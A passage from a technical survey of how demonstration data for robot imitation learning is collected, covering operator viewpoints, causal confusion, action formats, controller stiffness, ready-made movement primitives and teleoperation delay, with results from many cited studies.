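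| How the operator demonstrated | Correct arm | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| Stood in the room, saw the block and reached for it | 50% | 33% |
| Had the robot's view, but already knew where the block was and reached for it | 53% | 40% |
| Had the robot's view, made the robot lean over to look, then chose an arm | 100% | 60% |

Matching the operator's view to the robot's made almost no difference. The operator no longer saw the block directly but still knew where it was, and the policy had no access to that knowledge either. The policy could learn which arm to use only when the operator searched for the block on camera, because the block then appeared in the recorded images before the operator chose an arm. The person who sets up the scene should therefore not be the person who demonstrates.

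Correct arm choice improved by 47 percentage points over the matched view (95% confidence interval 27 to 64). The evidence on task success is weaker, since 18 successes against 12 in 30 trials could be chance. The search also seems to have helped only with choosing the arm. If no trial with the wrong arm succeeded, the policies completed the task at similar rates when they used the correct arm (10 of 15, 12 of 16 and 18 of 30 trials). The experiment used one task and one base model, but the 50% and 53% rates of correct arm choice are what the averaging argument predicts.

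Searching makes each demonstration longer, and the policy needs a memory of earlier images if the block leaves the view again before the robot acts. A filter that rejects demonstrations with long paths may also remove the movements that make the task learnable. The team recommends removing detours caused by awkward controls but keeping movements that gather information.

### Letting the operator look through the robot's camera

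An interface can make operators search by showing them only the view from a camera they steer. In *Vision in Action*, Xiong, Xu and colleagues (2025) mounted a camera on a six-joint robot arm that serves as a neck. The operator wears a VR headset and steers the camera by moving their head. The policy learns to move the neck as well as the two working arms. The tasks were taking an object out of a bag, moving a cup from one shelf to a saucer hidden under another, and putting a lime in a pot and then setting the pot on a trivet.

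The team recorded from every camera during the same demonstrations and then trained policies on different combinations of views. The policy using only the head camera beat the one using the common arrangement of a fixed chest camera and two wrist cameras by 45% in success rate. This comparison favours the head camera because the operators had worked from its images, so the chest-and-wrist policy had to imitate decisions based on a view it did not have. The result is good evidence that a policy should receive the view its operators used, but it doesn't show which cameras a robot should have.

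Adding the wrist cameras to the head camera lowered success by 18.33% on average. That figure is imprecise because each task had only 10 to 20 trials, but it suggests that extra sensors can hurt performance. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the head camera already supplied enough information, since the operators had needed nothing else.

The system also needs a third robot arm and a way to limit motion sickness. Because the robot's neck lags behind the operator's head, the software builds a 3D model of the scene and redraws the view from it as soon as the head moves. Teams that collect demonstrations without a robot can still record where people look. *ActiveUMI* (2025) records the position and orientation of the demonstrator's headset, and the policy learns to move the robot's head accordingly. If a task doesn't need a moving viewpoint, an ordinary screen showing the policy's camera images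 is cheaper and more comfortable. The same principle applies to software. OpenAI's WebGPT project showed its demonstrators much the same information as its model.

### Changing how the robot looks on screen

A display can also redraw the scene to make the task easier. In the mug experiment by Yamaguchi and colleagues, three groups of six novices made 600 attempts per group. The group that saw the robot hand as markers, with only the thumb and index finger in colour, succeeded 441 times. The group with all the markers in colour succeeded 352 times, and the group that saw the hand's real shape succeeded 320 times. The thumb-and-index group also reported the lowest mental demand.

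The extra demonstrations are valuable if the effect is real, but success rates varied widely within each group. The averages for the thumb-and-index group and the real-shape group were 20 points apart, with a standard error of about 13 points. The coloured markers also brightened within 8 cm of the mug, while the realistic hand did not. The advantage over the realistic hand could therefore come from seeing past the hand or from this signal.

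More demonstrations did not guarantee better ones. The thumb-and-index data was the weakest of the three sets when the policy's input was the 3D scan, and became the strongest only when the input changed to the marker positions. That change raised the group's policy success by 11 points within 400 steps, with gains in all five training runs. The group with all markers in colour had seen the same points that the policy received, yet its policy gained at most 0.7 points at any of the three reported step limits.

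A shared representation was not enough, just as a shared viewpoint was not enough for the hidden block. The study covers one task, and its results don't show why only one of the marker groups benefited. Still, the results are a reason to test a new display by training the intended policy rather than by counting successful demonstrations.

### When extra information makes a policy worse

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) showed that recording more information can also make a cloned policy worse. In its example, a car has a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well in the recordings, so a policy can achieve a low loss by braking whenever the light is on. On the road, the light stays off until the policy brakes, so a policy that brakes only when the light is on never starts braking. A policy trained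 with the dashboard hidden has to use other cues, such as a pedestrian in front of the car.

Causal confusion occurs when a policy relies on something that accompanies the demonstrator's action but does not cause it. de Haan and colleagues produced it in simple control tasks and Atari games by adding the demonstrator's previous action to the observation. Policies trained with this extra information needed many more demonstrations to match policies trained without it, or failed altogether.

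Ordinary validation does not catch the problem because the held-out demonstrations contain the same misleading cue. In the game Pong, the confused policy had lower error on held-out data but scored worse in play. De Haan and colleagues point to the same pattern in other researchers' earlier driving experiments. A policy given the car's past path predicted held-out actions better than one without it, but it drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions.

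Demonstration interfaces can easily create such cues. A lamp on the gripper that shows the last command, or a mode indicator drawn over the video, may help the operator but should not appear in the training images. These cues are simple to remove if somebody notices them. When nobody knows which input is misleading, the method of de Haan and colleagues can search for a good subset of the input variables. It trains a single network that works with any subset, then chooses one by running the policy and measuring its reward, or by asking the expert about a few situations in which the subsets lead to different actions.

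The copycat problem is a special case of causal confusion in which the policy sees a history of observations and learns to repeat its previous action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) can target it without further interaction because the misleading cue is known in advance. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) notes that each variety of causal confusion has needed its own fix, and that nobody has shown that any of these fixes works on another variety. The general alternative is to keep asking the expert for corrections, which takes a lot of the expert's time.

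### When memory helps

Memory can still help when a cue is missing, because a policy that can't see $u$ might work it out from what has happened so far. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, examined when this works, using a game with several levers. One lever is correct in each episode, and the expert knows which. The learner doesn't, but it gets feedback after every pull, which is sometimes wrong.

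Let $c$ be the correct lever, $a_i$ the lever pulled at step $i$ and $f_i$ the feedback. A learner trained only on the expert's recordings will interpret a history $h$ as if the expert had produced it:

$$p(c\mid h)\propto p(c)\prod_i \pi_E(a_i\mid c)\,p(f_i\mid a_i,c)$$

The factor $\pi_E(a_i\mid c)$ should be included only when the expert pulled the levers, because the expert's choice is evidence about which lever is correct and the learner's own choice is not. Suppose there are five levers, the expert is right 99% of the time, and the feedback is wrong 30% of the time. The learner pulls a lever at random and gets negative feedback. With the expert factor, it assigns that lever a probability of about 98% of being correct. Without the factor, the probability would be about 10%. The learner therefore pulls the same lever again and treats the repetition as more evidence that the lever is correct.

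Swamy and colleagues call this latching. In the settings where it occurred, the learner succeeded in about one in five episodes, even after 2,000 pulls. The same would happen in the corridor if a clone with memory learned from the teacher's own walks. The clone would choose a direction at random, treat its first step as if the teacher had taken it, and continue that way, possibly to the wrong end.

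The solution is to train the learner on situations it has produced. DAgger, a widely used method, runs the partly trained policy, asks the expert what to do in the situations it reaches, and adds the answers to the training data. Swamy and colleagues proved that learners trained on their own attempts can eventually match the expert's average performance if the history reveals the cue and early mistakes are recoverable. In simulated running tasks where only the expert knew the target speed, seeing the last five steps made learners trained by behavioural cloning perform worse, but caused no sharp decline in those trained with DAgger.

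The formula also explains why searching on camera helps. If the demonstrator knows only what is in the recorded history, their choice depends on $c$ only through that history. The expert factor is then the same for every $c$ and cancels out, so the policy can draw the right conclusion from its own history. This removes the latching caused by hidden knowledge, although a network can still learn misleading shortcuts like the brake-light one.

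Some cues that the demonstrator uses can't be recovered from the history. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives the example of a driving dataset with video but no sound, so the learner can't hear the horns that the driver could. The paper provides an algorithm that determines whether imitation is possible from a diagram of which variables influence which. Few teams will have such a diagram for a real kitchen, but in the driving example, recording sound with a microphone might be enough.

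### Showing the demonstrator less than the policy receives

A team can go further than matching the views and give the demonstrator less information than the policy will have. Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) did this in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, where operators used a SpaceMouse to insert differently shaped pegs into matching holes. Software masked the shape of the hole in the operator's video, while the recordings kept the full images. An operator who can see the hole turns the peg to fit and pushes, but one who can't has to try different positions until the peg goes in, a procedure that also works for other shapes.

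Training used square and star-shaped pegs, and the robot then made 24 attempts with each shape. The policy trained on ordinary demonstrations inserted an unfamiliar plus-shaped peg in 20% of attempts and an elliptical one in 17%. Blindfolding the demonstrators, with no other change, raised these rates to 100% and 96%.

Blindfolded demonstrations contain more steps, which could be an advantage. To check this in a maze game, Zisselman and colleagues trained another policy on enough ordinary demonstrations to match the total number of steps, but it still did poorly on new mazes. They also prove a bound on the loss in performance on new tasks. One of its terms grows with $\sqrt{I/m}$, where $I$ is the information about the specific task that reaches the demonstrator and $m$ is the number of tasks demonstrated. Halving $I$ reduces this term as much as doubling the number of tasks. The proof assumes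 a finite set of actions, so it doesn't strictly cover the robot.

Hiding information from the demonstrator doesn't cause the averaging problem, because the policy still receives everything the demonstrator used. But it slows collection. Demonstrations averaged about 149 steps with the blindfold and 72 without it across the five training pegs. The policy also needs memory to reproduce a search, and each task may need its own blindfold.

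Hiding too much from operators is harmful. When the team added heavy random noise to the video instead of masking the hole, operators succeeded in only 58% of attempts, and the policy's success with the plus-shaped peg fell back to 21%. Moderate noise gave 96%. A team should try a blindfold on a few operators first, and weaken it if those operators cannot complete the task reliably.

### Having people mark the cues they used

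Demonstrators can also point out which parts of the scene mattered. This addresses causal confusion but not missing information. In *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025), a person sticks small printed markers on the relevant objects and describes them aloud while demonstrating. Someone teaching a robot to make coffee might mark the cup and the coffee machine but not the sugar box.

The software finds the marked and named objects in the images and blacks out everything else. It trains the policy on these masked images and requires part of the policy's internal representation to predict the marker positions. The software then paints over the markers in the full images, and a second network learns to extract the same representation from these images. The trained robot therefore needs no markers or spoken explanations.

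Ten people tested the system by teaching a robot to put a cup under a coffee machine. Each had five minutes to teach with markers and speech, and five minutes to teach by demonstration alone, with the order balanced across participants. Marking the cues left time for about 9 demonstrations instead of 11. Dai and colleagues then trained policies on samples representing seven minutes of teaching with each method. The policy trained with the marked cues succeeded in more than 77% of tests, compared with about 40% for ordinary behavioural cloning.

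Participants needed less than 15 seconds to place the markers, which is little time compared with the apparent benefit of the extra information. However, the tests covered nine arrangements with three training runs each, and eight of the ten participants had interacted with robots before. CIVIL also uses a pretrained model to find objects, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of what people said from that of the software that used it.

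In a simulated block-picking task, the training demonstrations had the block on the left or right of a table. With 120 demonstrations, the CIVIL policy almost always picked up a block placed in the middle, while the alternatives succeeded less than 20% of the time. Part of that advantage may come from extra images of random scenes with labelled object positions, which plain behavioural cloning could not use.

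The approach assumes that people know what they relied on. *GABRIL* (2025) instead uses the demonstrator's recorded gaze to indicate which parts of the image mattered. This requires eye tracking but no deliberate marking. Gaze is an imperfect substitute because people sometimes look at things that don't affect their decision and sometimes notice things without looking straight at them.

### Choosing a remedy

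A quick test can help distinguish a missing cue from a misleading one. Someone who did not see the demonstration watches a recording of only the policy's inputs, stops just before an important decision, and guesses what the operator did next. If their guesses over several recordings are no better than chance, the cue is probably missing from the inputs, and marking objects or collecting more of the same recordings will not help.

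The team can then add a sensor or ask operators to search. An extra sensor keeps demonstrations short and is the only option for events that no camera movement could reveal, such as a horn sounding. But every robot that runs the policy needs the same sensor, and its input may introduce misleading cues. Searching needs no new hardware if the existing cameras can move to see the object. Operators should agree on a search order so that the policy doesn't learn a mixture of searches. Those in *Vision in Action*, for example, always checked the lower shelf first.

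If the observer guesses correctly but the policy fails when the background or layout changes, the policy is probably using the wrong cue. The easiest response is to remove inputs that reveal the operator's previous command. If people can name the relevant objects, marking them is worth trying next. DAgger-style corrections are more general but require an expert throughout training. Blindfolding the demonstrator is most useful when the policy must handle many variations of a task and the team can demonstrate only a few.

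## Choosing what is recorded as an action

The policy learns only from the numbers the recorder stores, and the recorder can store the same movement in several formats. Software can convert some of these formats into one another afterwards, but others leave out information that cannot be recovered.

### One movement in six formats

A hypothetical arm has two 30 cm links and moves in a plane. Its gripper starts 40 cm from the shoulder and moves straight outwards in three 1 cm steps. Over those steps, the shoulder angle falls from 48.2° to 44.2° and the elbow bend falls from 96.4° to 88.4°.

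| Format | Gripper distance (cm) | Shoulder and elbow (degrees) |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 41, 42, 43 | (46.9, 93.8), (45.6, 91.1), (44.2, 88.4) |
| Per-step delta | +1, +1, +1 | (−1.3, −2.6), (−1.3, −2.6), (−1.4, −2.7) |
| Chunk-relative | +1, +2, +3 | (−1.3, −2.6), (−2.6, −5.2), (−4.0, −7.9) |

An absolute target is the position the arm should reach. A per-step delta is the change in position from the previous step. A chunk-relative target is the change from the arm's position when the policy predicted the current action chunk.

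The middle column uses end-effector coordinates, which describe the gripper. To follow them, the robot must compute suitable joint angles. This calculation, called inverse kinematics, becomes unreliable in some arm postures. The right-hand column uses joint coordinates, which do not need this calculation, but the policy then has to learn the arm's geometry because equal steps of the gripper correspond to unequal steps of the joints.

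The formats also differ in how errors accumulate. If every number the policy outputs is 1 mm too large, the third gripper target is 1 mm off in the absolute and chunk-relative formats, but 3 mm off with per-step deltas because the errors add up. Absolute targets, however, depend on where the arm is. If the same reach starts 10 cm farther out, the absolute targets become 51, 52, 53, while the chunk-relative targets are still +1, +2, +3. Deltas in joint coordinates also cancel a constant error in a joint sensor's zero point, although the error remains in the policy's observations.

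### Delta or absolute targets

In *Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies*, Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained more than 500 policies and ran over 13,000 trials on real robots. They used ten simulated tasks and four real ones, which ranged from touching a cube to passing a cube from one arm into a bowl held by the other. For the main comparison, they collected 250 demonstrations per real task and 50 per simulated task. They spread the starting positions evenly over a grid and gave partial credit in the real tasks, such as half a point for touching a cup without lifting it.

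They first compared the two kinds of delta. Chunk-relative targets did better than per-step deltas on all three tasks, by about 10% on average. This fits a bound they prove, in which the worst-case error in the executed actions grows in proportion to chunk length for per-step deltas and stays constant for the other two formats.

The main comparison therefore used chunk-relative targets as its delta format. With end-effector coordinates, switching from absolute targets to deltas raised the average score from 63.4 to 78.4 for regression policies, which output a single answer, and from 71.9 to 82.9 for flow policies. With joint coordinates, it rose from 71.2 to 79.7 for regression policies and from 79.6 to 88.0 for flow policies. Each format used the number of actions per prediction that had worked best for it in a preliminary test, 30 for deltas and 60 for absolute targets. Absolute targets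 scored higher on a few tasks.

Joint coordinates outperformed end-effector coordinates in these averages, and their lead grew with more data and longer training. End-effector coordinates tended to do better when a policy learned from two different robot arms or started from the pretrained model $\pi_0$. Feng and colleagues attribute this to gripper positions, unlike joint angles, meaning much the same thing on any arm.

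*When Do Discrete Actions Make Good Continuous Controllers?* (Yi, Dasgupta and colleagues, October 2026) made a similar comparison on RoboCasa, a simulated benchmark of kitchen tasks. It tested regression and flow policies, each in a version that outputs continuous numbers and a version that chooses among 512 bins for each coordinate, much as a language model chooses a token. All four had the lowest success with absolute targets. Compared with chunk-relative targets, absolute targets lowered success by 21.4 points (regression) and 13.7 points (flow) for the continuous versions, but by only 2.4 and 6.9 points for the binned versions.

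The case against per-step deltas looks weaker here. Chunk-relative targets led for three of the four policies, but never by more than 2.5 points. Each figure came from the best of five saved versions of a policy, so gaps of this size mean little. The two studies also define per-step deltas differently. Yi and colleagues add each delta to the position the robot has actually reached when it receives the command, while Feng and colleagues sum the predicted deltas. A team that uses per-step deltas should check which method its software uses.

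Results with joint and end-effector coordinates differed by at most 0.8 points for every policy in the October study. Those policies started from $\pi_0$ weights, and $\pi_0$ was also one of the cases in the larger study where joint coordinates lost their advantage. The evidence for avoiding absolute targets is therefore stronger than the evidence for either coordinate system. The choice of coordinates depends more on whether the data must be usable for several robots.

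### Commanded and achieved positions

Every format in the table can record either the commanded position, which is where the operator told the arm to go, or the achieved position, which is where the joint sensors measured it to be. When the arm moves freely, the two differ mainly because it lags behind the command. To press a button, the operator commands a point beyond its surface, but a log of achieved positions shows only the gripper touching the button. The pressing force is lost, as it was in the hand-guided sanitiser demonstrations.

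ALOHA, a low-cost system from 2023 with two leader arms and two follower arms, avoids this loss. It records the leader's positions as the actions, and the policy learns to predict them from observations of the follower. If the operator pushes the leader 2 cm past the point where the follower stops, the recorded action includes those 2 cm.

*Mind the Gap* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared this scheme with two others on low-cost arms. One clones the follower's achieved positions. The other trains the policy to predict the leader's commands, as ALOHA does, but also gives it the commands already sent. None of the policies received force, touch or motor-current readings. The table shows successes in 20 trials for policies built on $\pi_0$.

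| Task | Achieved positions as actions | Commands as actions | Commands as actions and as input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a microwave's door button | 0 | 18 | 20 |
| Insert a plug, holes visible | 0 | 19 | 19 |
| Insert a plug, holes hidden | 0 | 8 | 16 |
| Wipe off every ink mark | 1 | 4 | 18 |

The policy that cloned achieved positions stopped at the button every time. It also reproduced the gripper's measured width instead of the tighter width the operator had commanded, so the plug slipped during insertion.

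The scheme in the last column improves on ALOHA's because the policy can use the gap between commanded and actual position to detect resistance. If the arm reaches its commanded position, nothing is in the way. In controlled presses against a rigid surface, the gap tracked the contact force closely ($R^2$ above 0.95). But the force for a given gap changed by as much as 81% between two arm postures, so the gap is only a rough measure of force.

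Earlier commands can even replace a missing cue. In one task, the robot had to sort objects that looked identical but weighed either 50 g or 350 g. The operators knew which was which, but the policy was not given this information. A diffusion policy that predicted commands without earlier ones as input sorted 20 of 36 correctly, close to chance. With the earlier commands as input, it sorted 41 of 46 correctly, because a heavier object makes the arm sag further below its commanded height.

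This input is also the operator's previous action, and de Haan and colleagues found that a policy given its previous action can learn to simply repeat it. Extending the record of positions and commands from one step to nine caused this problem here, lowering success at inserting the plug with visible holes from 19 in 20 to 12 in 20. Weight sorting needed the longer history because the sag appears only during the lift. A team should start with the latest command alone and lengthen the history only if the task depends on changes over time.

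### Learning the motion and working out the command later

Commands have a drawback too, because they suit the particular robot that received them. In *SPACE*, Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2026) used two Franka arms of the same model, built in 2022 and 2024, with the same controller software. A policy trained to output commands moved a box from the floor to a desk in 98% of attempts on the arm used for the demonstrations, but in 18% on the other arm.

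Their alternative trains the policy to predict the gripper's achieved displacement, $\Delta p_t=p_{t+1}-p_t$. A small adapter then converts the prediction into a command for the robot at hand:

$$\hat u_t=W_t\,\Delta p_t+b_t$$

The robot first makes random movements for about a minute, and a linear regression on these gives the starting values of $W$ and $b$. During the task, the adapter compares each command with the movement that followed and adjusts both values.

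With this method, the success rate on the second arm was 84%. The system also worked when the original set-up was changed. When the box weighed 530 g instead of 90 g, it succeeded in 92% of attempts and the command policy in none. When the controller was 1.5 times as stiff as in training, it succeeded in all 20 attempts and the command policy in none. The adapter is essential. In tests that combined data from two robot models, sending the predicted displacements to the robot without the adapter failed every time because the arm fell short.

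Lee and colleagues acknowledge that displacement does not specify force. Once the gripper has stopped against a button, the recorded displacement is zero however hard the operator pushes. The adapter's update rule can still build up a push, because $b$ keeps growing while the policy predicts movement and the arm stays still. But the adapter's learning rate, not the demonstration, determines the strength of that push.

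The two papers agree that cloning commands alone is a weak approach. When Xu and colleagues attached a 500 g weight to their robot's arm, the policy that predicted commands without seeing earlier ones failed all ten attempts at the microwave task, while the policy that saw them succeeded in eight. Both remedies use the gap between command and motion. One gives it to the policy as an input, and the other uses it inside the adapter.

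When the data come from one type of robot with a fixed controller and the task involves pressing or gripping firmly, the policy should predict commands and receive the latest ones as input. Predicting displacement is better when the data come from several robots. It is also the natural choice for hand-held grippers and hand guidance, which produce no commands to record. Neither paper tests a solution for contact-heavy tasks with data from several robots. Lee and colleagues suggest predicting the desired force alongside the displacement.

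### How the robot's controller shapes demonstrations

The stiffer the robot's controller, the less far past a surface the operator must aim to apply a given force. A 20-newton push needs a target 4 cm beyond the surface with the controller in the sanitiser example, but only 4 mm with one ten times as stiff. The same push therefore produces different training targets on different controllers. A 1 mm error by the policy also changes the force by 0.5 newtons on the soft arm and 5 newtons on the stiff one.

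*Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* compares compliant and stiff control on four tasks, including door opening and block stacking, with 30 attempts per task in each mode.

| Task | Success, compliant | Success, stiff | Peak force, compliant (N) | Peak force, stiff (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack blocks | 100% | 100% | 12.1 | 11.2 |
| Open a door | 100% | 83.3% | 34.6 | 120.5 |
| Wipe a whiteboard | 100% | 80.0% | 29.2 | 94.4 |
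| Carry a box with two arms (left, right) | 100% | 86.7% | 32.7, 25.7 | 72.6, 85.3 |

The controller matters most where something restricts the arm's path. A door handle moves along an arc, and a stiff arm commanded slightly off that arc pulls against the hinge until the operator corrects it. When two arms carry a box, any mismatch between their movements squeezes or stretches it. The recording includes the operator's corrections even when the attempt succeeds. The force figures come from single representative attempts, and the difference in success at carrying the box (30 against 26) could be chance. Even so, tasks that need compliance seem to be common. The AgiBot team judged that 18.5% of its 207,030 hours of recordings came from tasks that clearly require compliant control, and another 38.7% from tasks that would benefit from it.

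These trials measured operators rather than policies. In *Tune to Learn*, Bronars, Park and Agrawal (2026) studied policies, varying the controller's stiffness and its damping, which resists fast movement. To separate the controller's effect from differences between demonstrations, they started from simulated demonstrations recorded as motor torques. For each setting, they calculated position commands that would produce almost the same movement and trained a policy on them.

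Across six tasks, behavioural cloning worked best with a compliant, overdamped controller, which returns to its target slowly and without overshooting. Policies trained for these settings fitted their data less closely than those trained for stiff settings but succeeded more often, so a team that compared controllers by training loss would pick the wrong one. Compliant control requires larger and less predictable commands, but a given error produces less force.

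The advantage remained when the whole process was carried out on a real arm, with 100 new demonstrations for each of four settings. People also did not find compliant control harder to use. Twelve participants pushed a box with a SpaceMouse in 1,297 trials, and compliant, overdamped settings roughly matched or beat the others on success and ratings. However, each participant had first adjusted the SpaceMouse's scaling for each setting. With one fixed scaling, the soft arm might well have felt sluggish.

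Bronars and colleagues also examined how closely the robots in DROID and several other large datasets followed their commands, and concluded that stiff control is the unstated default. Few datasets report their controller settings. A team that trains on commands should choose its controller before collecting data, record the settings and keep them for deployment, because a change in stiffness badly affected the command policy in *SPACE*.

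### Recording a trigger instead of a movement

Some movements are awkward to demonstrate through any controller. A person can't turn a wrist through several full revolutions or return to exactly the same viewpoint, but a robot does both easily. *Hybrid Imitation Learning* lets the operator start ready-made movements, called Teleoperation Augmentation Primitives, by speech, a menu or a button. One unscrews a cap, another returns the arm to a saved viewpoint, and a third locks the gripper's orientation while the operator moves it. An anchor primitive only stores the current pose for later use.

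The recorder adds one channel to the action for each primitive, set to +1 near the start of the primitive and −1 otherwise. The policy learns to predict this channel along with ordinary movements. When the predicted value rises above zero, the primitive takes over until it finishes. If the +1 begins exactly at the button press, the policy may learn to trigger the primitive from whatever movement came before it, so the label can start a few steps later.

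In a controlled test, the researchers replaced part of each existing simulated demonstration with a primitive and kept the demonstrations that still succeeded. In a task that involved putting a nut on a peg, a diffusion policy trained on the original demonstrations succeeded in 37.2% of 1,500 attempts. Success rose to 53.1% with the primitive and its trigger, but was only 29.7% when the policy learned the primitive's motion as ordinary actions, without a trigger channel. The corresponding figures for putting a mug in a drawer were 20.3%, 32.3% and 24.3%. The benefit thus came mostly from handing control to the primitive rather than from cleaner movements in the data.

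In the real-robot experiment, both policies were trained on demonstrations that contained primitives, but only one could trigger them. The largest difference was in unscrewing a cap, where that policy succeeded in 14 of 21 attempts and the other in 8 of 21. A closed cap looks almost the same as one turned once, so the policy without a trigger often lifted too early, whereas the primitive makes a fixed number of turns. With so few attempts, the gap could be chance, but the failures are consistent with this explanation.

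One drawback of primitives is that someone must write one for each kind of movement. Another is that the primitives tested run without checking whether they are working. In the mug task, the policy sometimes started the carrying movement with an empty gripper, and all of those attempts failed. The paper did not measure operators' workload, and in the simulated tests no operator had pressed a button.

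### What the format makes impossible to learn

A policy can't learn to distinguish two behaviours that leave identical recordings. If a log contains only images and achieved positions, a light press and a hard press on a rigid surface can look the same, and a policy trained on that log then can't learn when to press hard. Some datasets, including the one Yi and colleagues used, record the gripper only as open or closed. A policy that outputs only those two values can't learn to hold an egg more gently than a tin.

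End-effector coordinates don't record the elbow's position. An arm with seven joints can hold its gripper in one place with the elbow high or low, and an operator working inside a cupboard may keep the elbow low to avoid a shelf. If the actions describe only the gripper, the inverse kinematics software sets the elbow's position. Primitives limit a policy in a similar way. A policy that can only start a five-turn unscrewing movement can't use it to make six turns, and a language agent can't issue a command that isn't on its menu.

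A team can switch between absolute, per-step and chunk-relative targets after collection, because software can compute any of them from a log of the targets and the arm's position at each step. Software can also compute gripper positions from joint angles, but a gripper position doesn't uniquely determine the joint angles. The safest log therefore contains both commanded and achieved joint positions, the gripper's command as a continuous value, any primitive the operator triggered, and the controller's settings. With this log, the team can change the policy's action format without collecting the demonstrations again.

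## Measuring delay, pauses and speed

A team has to know how long the delay is and where it arises to keep it from causing overshoots and waits in the recordings. A log of software speed leaves out much of this delay.

### Adding up the delay around the loop

*Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* adds up the time between an operator's command and the moment its effect appears on the operator's display:

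$$T=c+p+\max_i r_i+v$$

Here $c$ is the time the command takes to reach the robot, and $p$ is the delay from processing it, for example in filters and inverse kinematics. Body part $i$ takes $r_i$ to respond, and $v$ is the delay of the camera and video link. The formula takes the maximum over the parts the task needs, on the assumption that they move at the same time, so the slowest determines when the movement is complete.

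In a hypothetical robot, the command takes 10 ms, processing 40 ms and the video 90 ms. The arm responds in 80 ms, the waist in 120 ms and the gripper in 150 ms. The gripper is the slowest part, so the loop takes 10 + 40 + 150 + 90 = 290 ms, and a faster arm would not shorten it. Speeding up the gripper by 50 ms would save only 30 ms, because the waist would then be the slowest part.

Delays add up when one part has to wait for another. In a pick-and-place task, the gripper closes once and opens once, and the arm waits both times, so every extra 100 ms of gripper delay adds about 200 ms to the task.

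The delay a filter adds depends little on how long the filter takes to run. Suppose a smoothing filter averages the last 20 hand positions, sampled 100 times a second. The calculation is almost instant, but if the hand moves steadily, the average is the hand's position 95 ms earlier. The AgiBot team found filter settings that took less than 0.01 ms to run but delayed some movements by more than 200 ms.

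The motor controller is another source. *ExtremControl* (2026), a system in which a humanoid robot copies its operator's body movements, attributes much of the delay in earlier systems to controllers that receive only a target position. Such a controller pulls the joint towards the target while a damping term resists all movement, including the movement the operator wants. The solution is to pass on a fraction $\eta$ of the target's speed as well, so that the damping resists only departures from that speed. For slow movements, the remaining lag is

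$$\ell\approx\frac{2(1-\eta)}{\omega_n}$$

where $\omega_n$ is the joint's natural frequency, a measure of how briskly it returns to its target. At 10 radians per second, the lag falls from 200 ms with $\eta=0$ to 20 ms with $\eta=0.9$. The saving in practice was about 70 ms, since the learned controller that moves the robot's body could already compensate for part of the lag.

### Measuring the delay with a camera

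*ExtremControl* measures the delay between the operator's hand and the robot's from video alone. The operator moves one hand back and forth with the robot in the same shot. Software estimates how fast the image moves around each hand and plots this as two curves over time. The delay is the time shift that best aligns them. Published videos of other humanoid systems gave delays from about 178 ms to more than 700 ms. The paper's own system had a delay of 54 ms with wired motion capture and 64 ms with a wireless VR set.

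This method leaves out the video delay, which matters to anyone who watches the robot on a screen. Filming the operator's hand next to that screen should capture the full delay between the hand moving and the robot moving on screen. A 240 frames-per-second camera is better for this than a 30 frames-per-second one, whose frames are 33 ms apart.

The spread of the control delay is worth recording as well as the average, because people can partly adapt to a constant delay by aiming ahead, but they can't do this if the delay keeps changing. *Deep Imitation Learning for Humanoid Loco-manipulation through Human Teleoperation* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2023) reports a control delay of 122 ± 190 ms on its real robot, and the average alone would hide that variation.

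### What delay does to operators

The AgiBot team added delay to a simulated robot whose loop otherwise took about 33 ms. Operators moved the gripper to randomly placed targets as quickly as they could, ten times per condition. With a 2 cm target, the average time was about 13 seconds without added delay, 26 seconds with 200 ms added and 62 seconds with 800 ms added. Each extra 100 ms added about 6 seconds, roughly 60 times the delay itself. This makes sense if the operator has to wait for the picture to update after every small correction.

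In its tests of faster tasks, *ExtremControl* delayed the operator's movements by a few frames before sending them to the robot. Each result comes from ten trials.

| Total delay | Ping-pong balls returned | Time balancing a ball | Time to stack cubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 50 ms | 80% | 7.3 s | 7.6 s |
| about 100 ms | 60% | 3.6 s | 8.3 s |
| about 150 ms | 30% | 1.3 s | 9.5 s |
| about 200 ms | 20% | 1.5 s | 10.1 s |

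The drop from eight returns to two is unlikely to be chance, even with so few trials. The evidence for a slowdown in cube stacking is weaker because the times varied between trials.

*Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* recommends keeping delay below about 100 ms and reports little benefit from reducing it further. That fits its task, in which the target stays still. But in the ball-balancing task, operators kept the ball on the paddle twice as long at 50 ms as at 100 ms. A team recording catching, balancing or pouring should probably aim for a shorter delay than one recording box placement.

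None of these experiments trained a policy on the delayed demonstrations. Seo and colleagues added delays of 250 ms and 500 ms to a simulated humanoid, and operators reported more workload and performed worse. They argue that the extra workload also lowers the quality of the demonstrations, but they did not test this by training on them. Delay certainly reduces the amount of data collected, because fewer attempts succeed. If two attempts in ten succeed instead of eight, the team needs four times as many attempts to collect the same number of successes.

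### Pauses from switching between body parts

An interface can slow people down even when it responds instantly. If one pair of hand controllers drives the robot's base, waist, head and arms, the operator has to press a button to switch between these parts and can move only some of them at a time. The AgiBot team removed this restriction in two steps and timed 30 trials of each version.

| Who or what moves each part | Pick from floor, place behind | Wipe two spots on a table |
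|---|---|---|
| Hand controllers move everything | 35.7 s | 27.0 s |
| Software positions the waist | 26.7 s | 19.3 s |
| Software positions the waist, headset drives base and head | 16.7 s | 15.3 s |

Compared with having operators switch modes, the full change shortened the median time by 53% on the floor task and 43% on the wiping task. Automating the waist accounted for roughly half of the saving on the floor task and two thirds on the wiping task, so part of the benefit comes from giving the operator less to do.

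The remedy works only if operators use it. In the company's collection logs, novices tended to move one body part at a time, while experienced operators overlapped their movements more often. As with delay, this test measured how long operators took, and no policies were trained.

### How much of a detour the policy keeps

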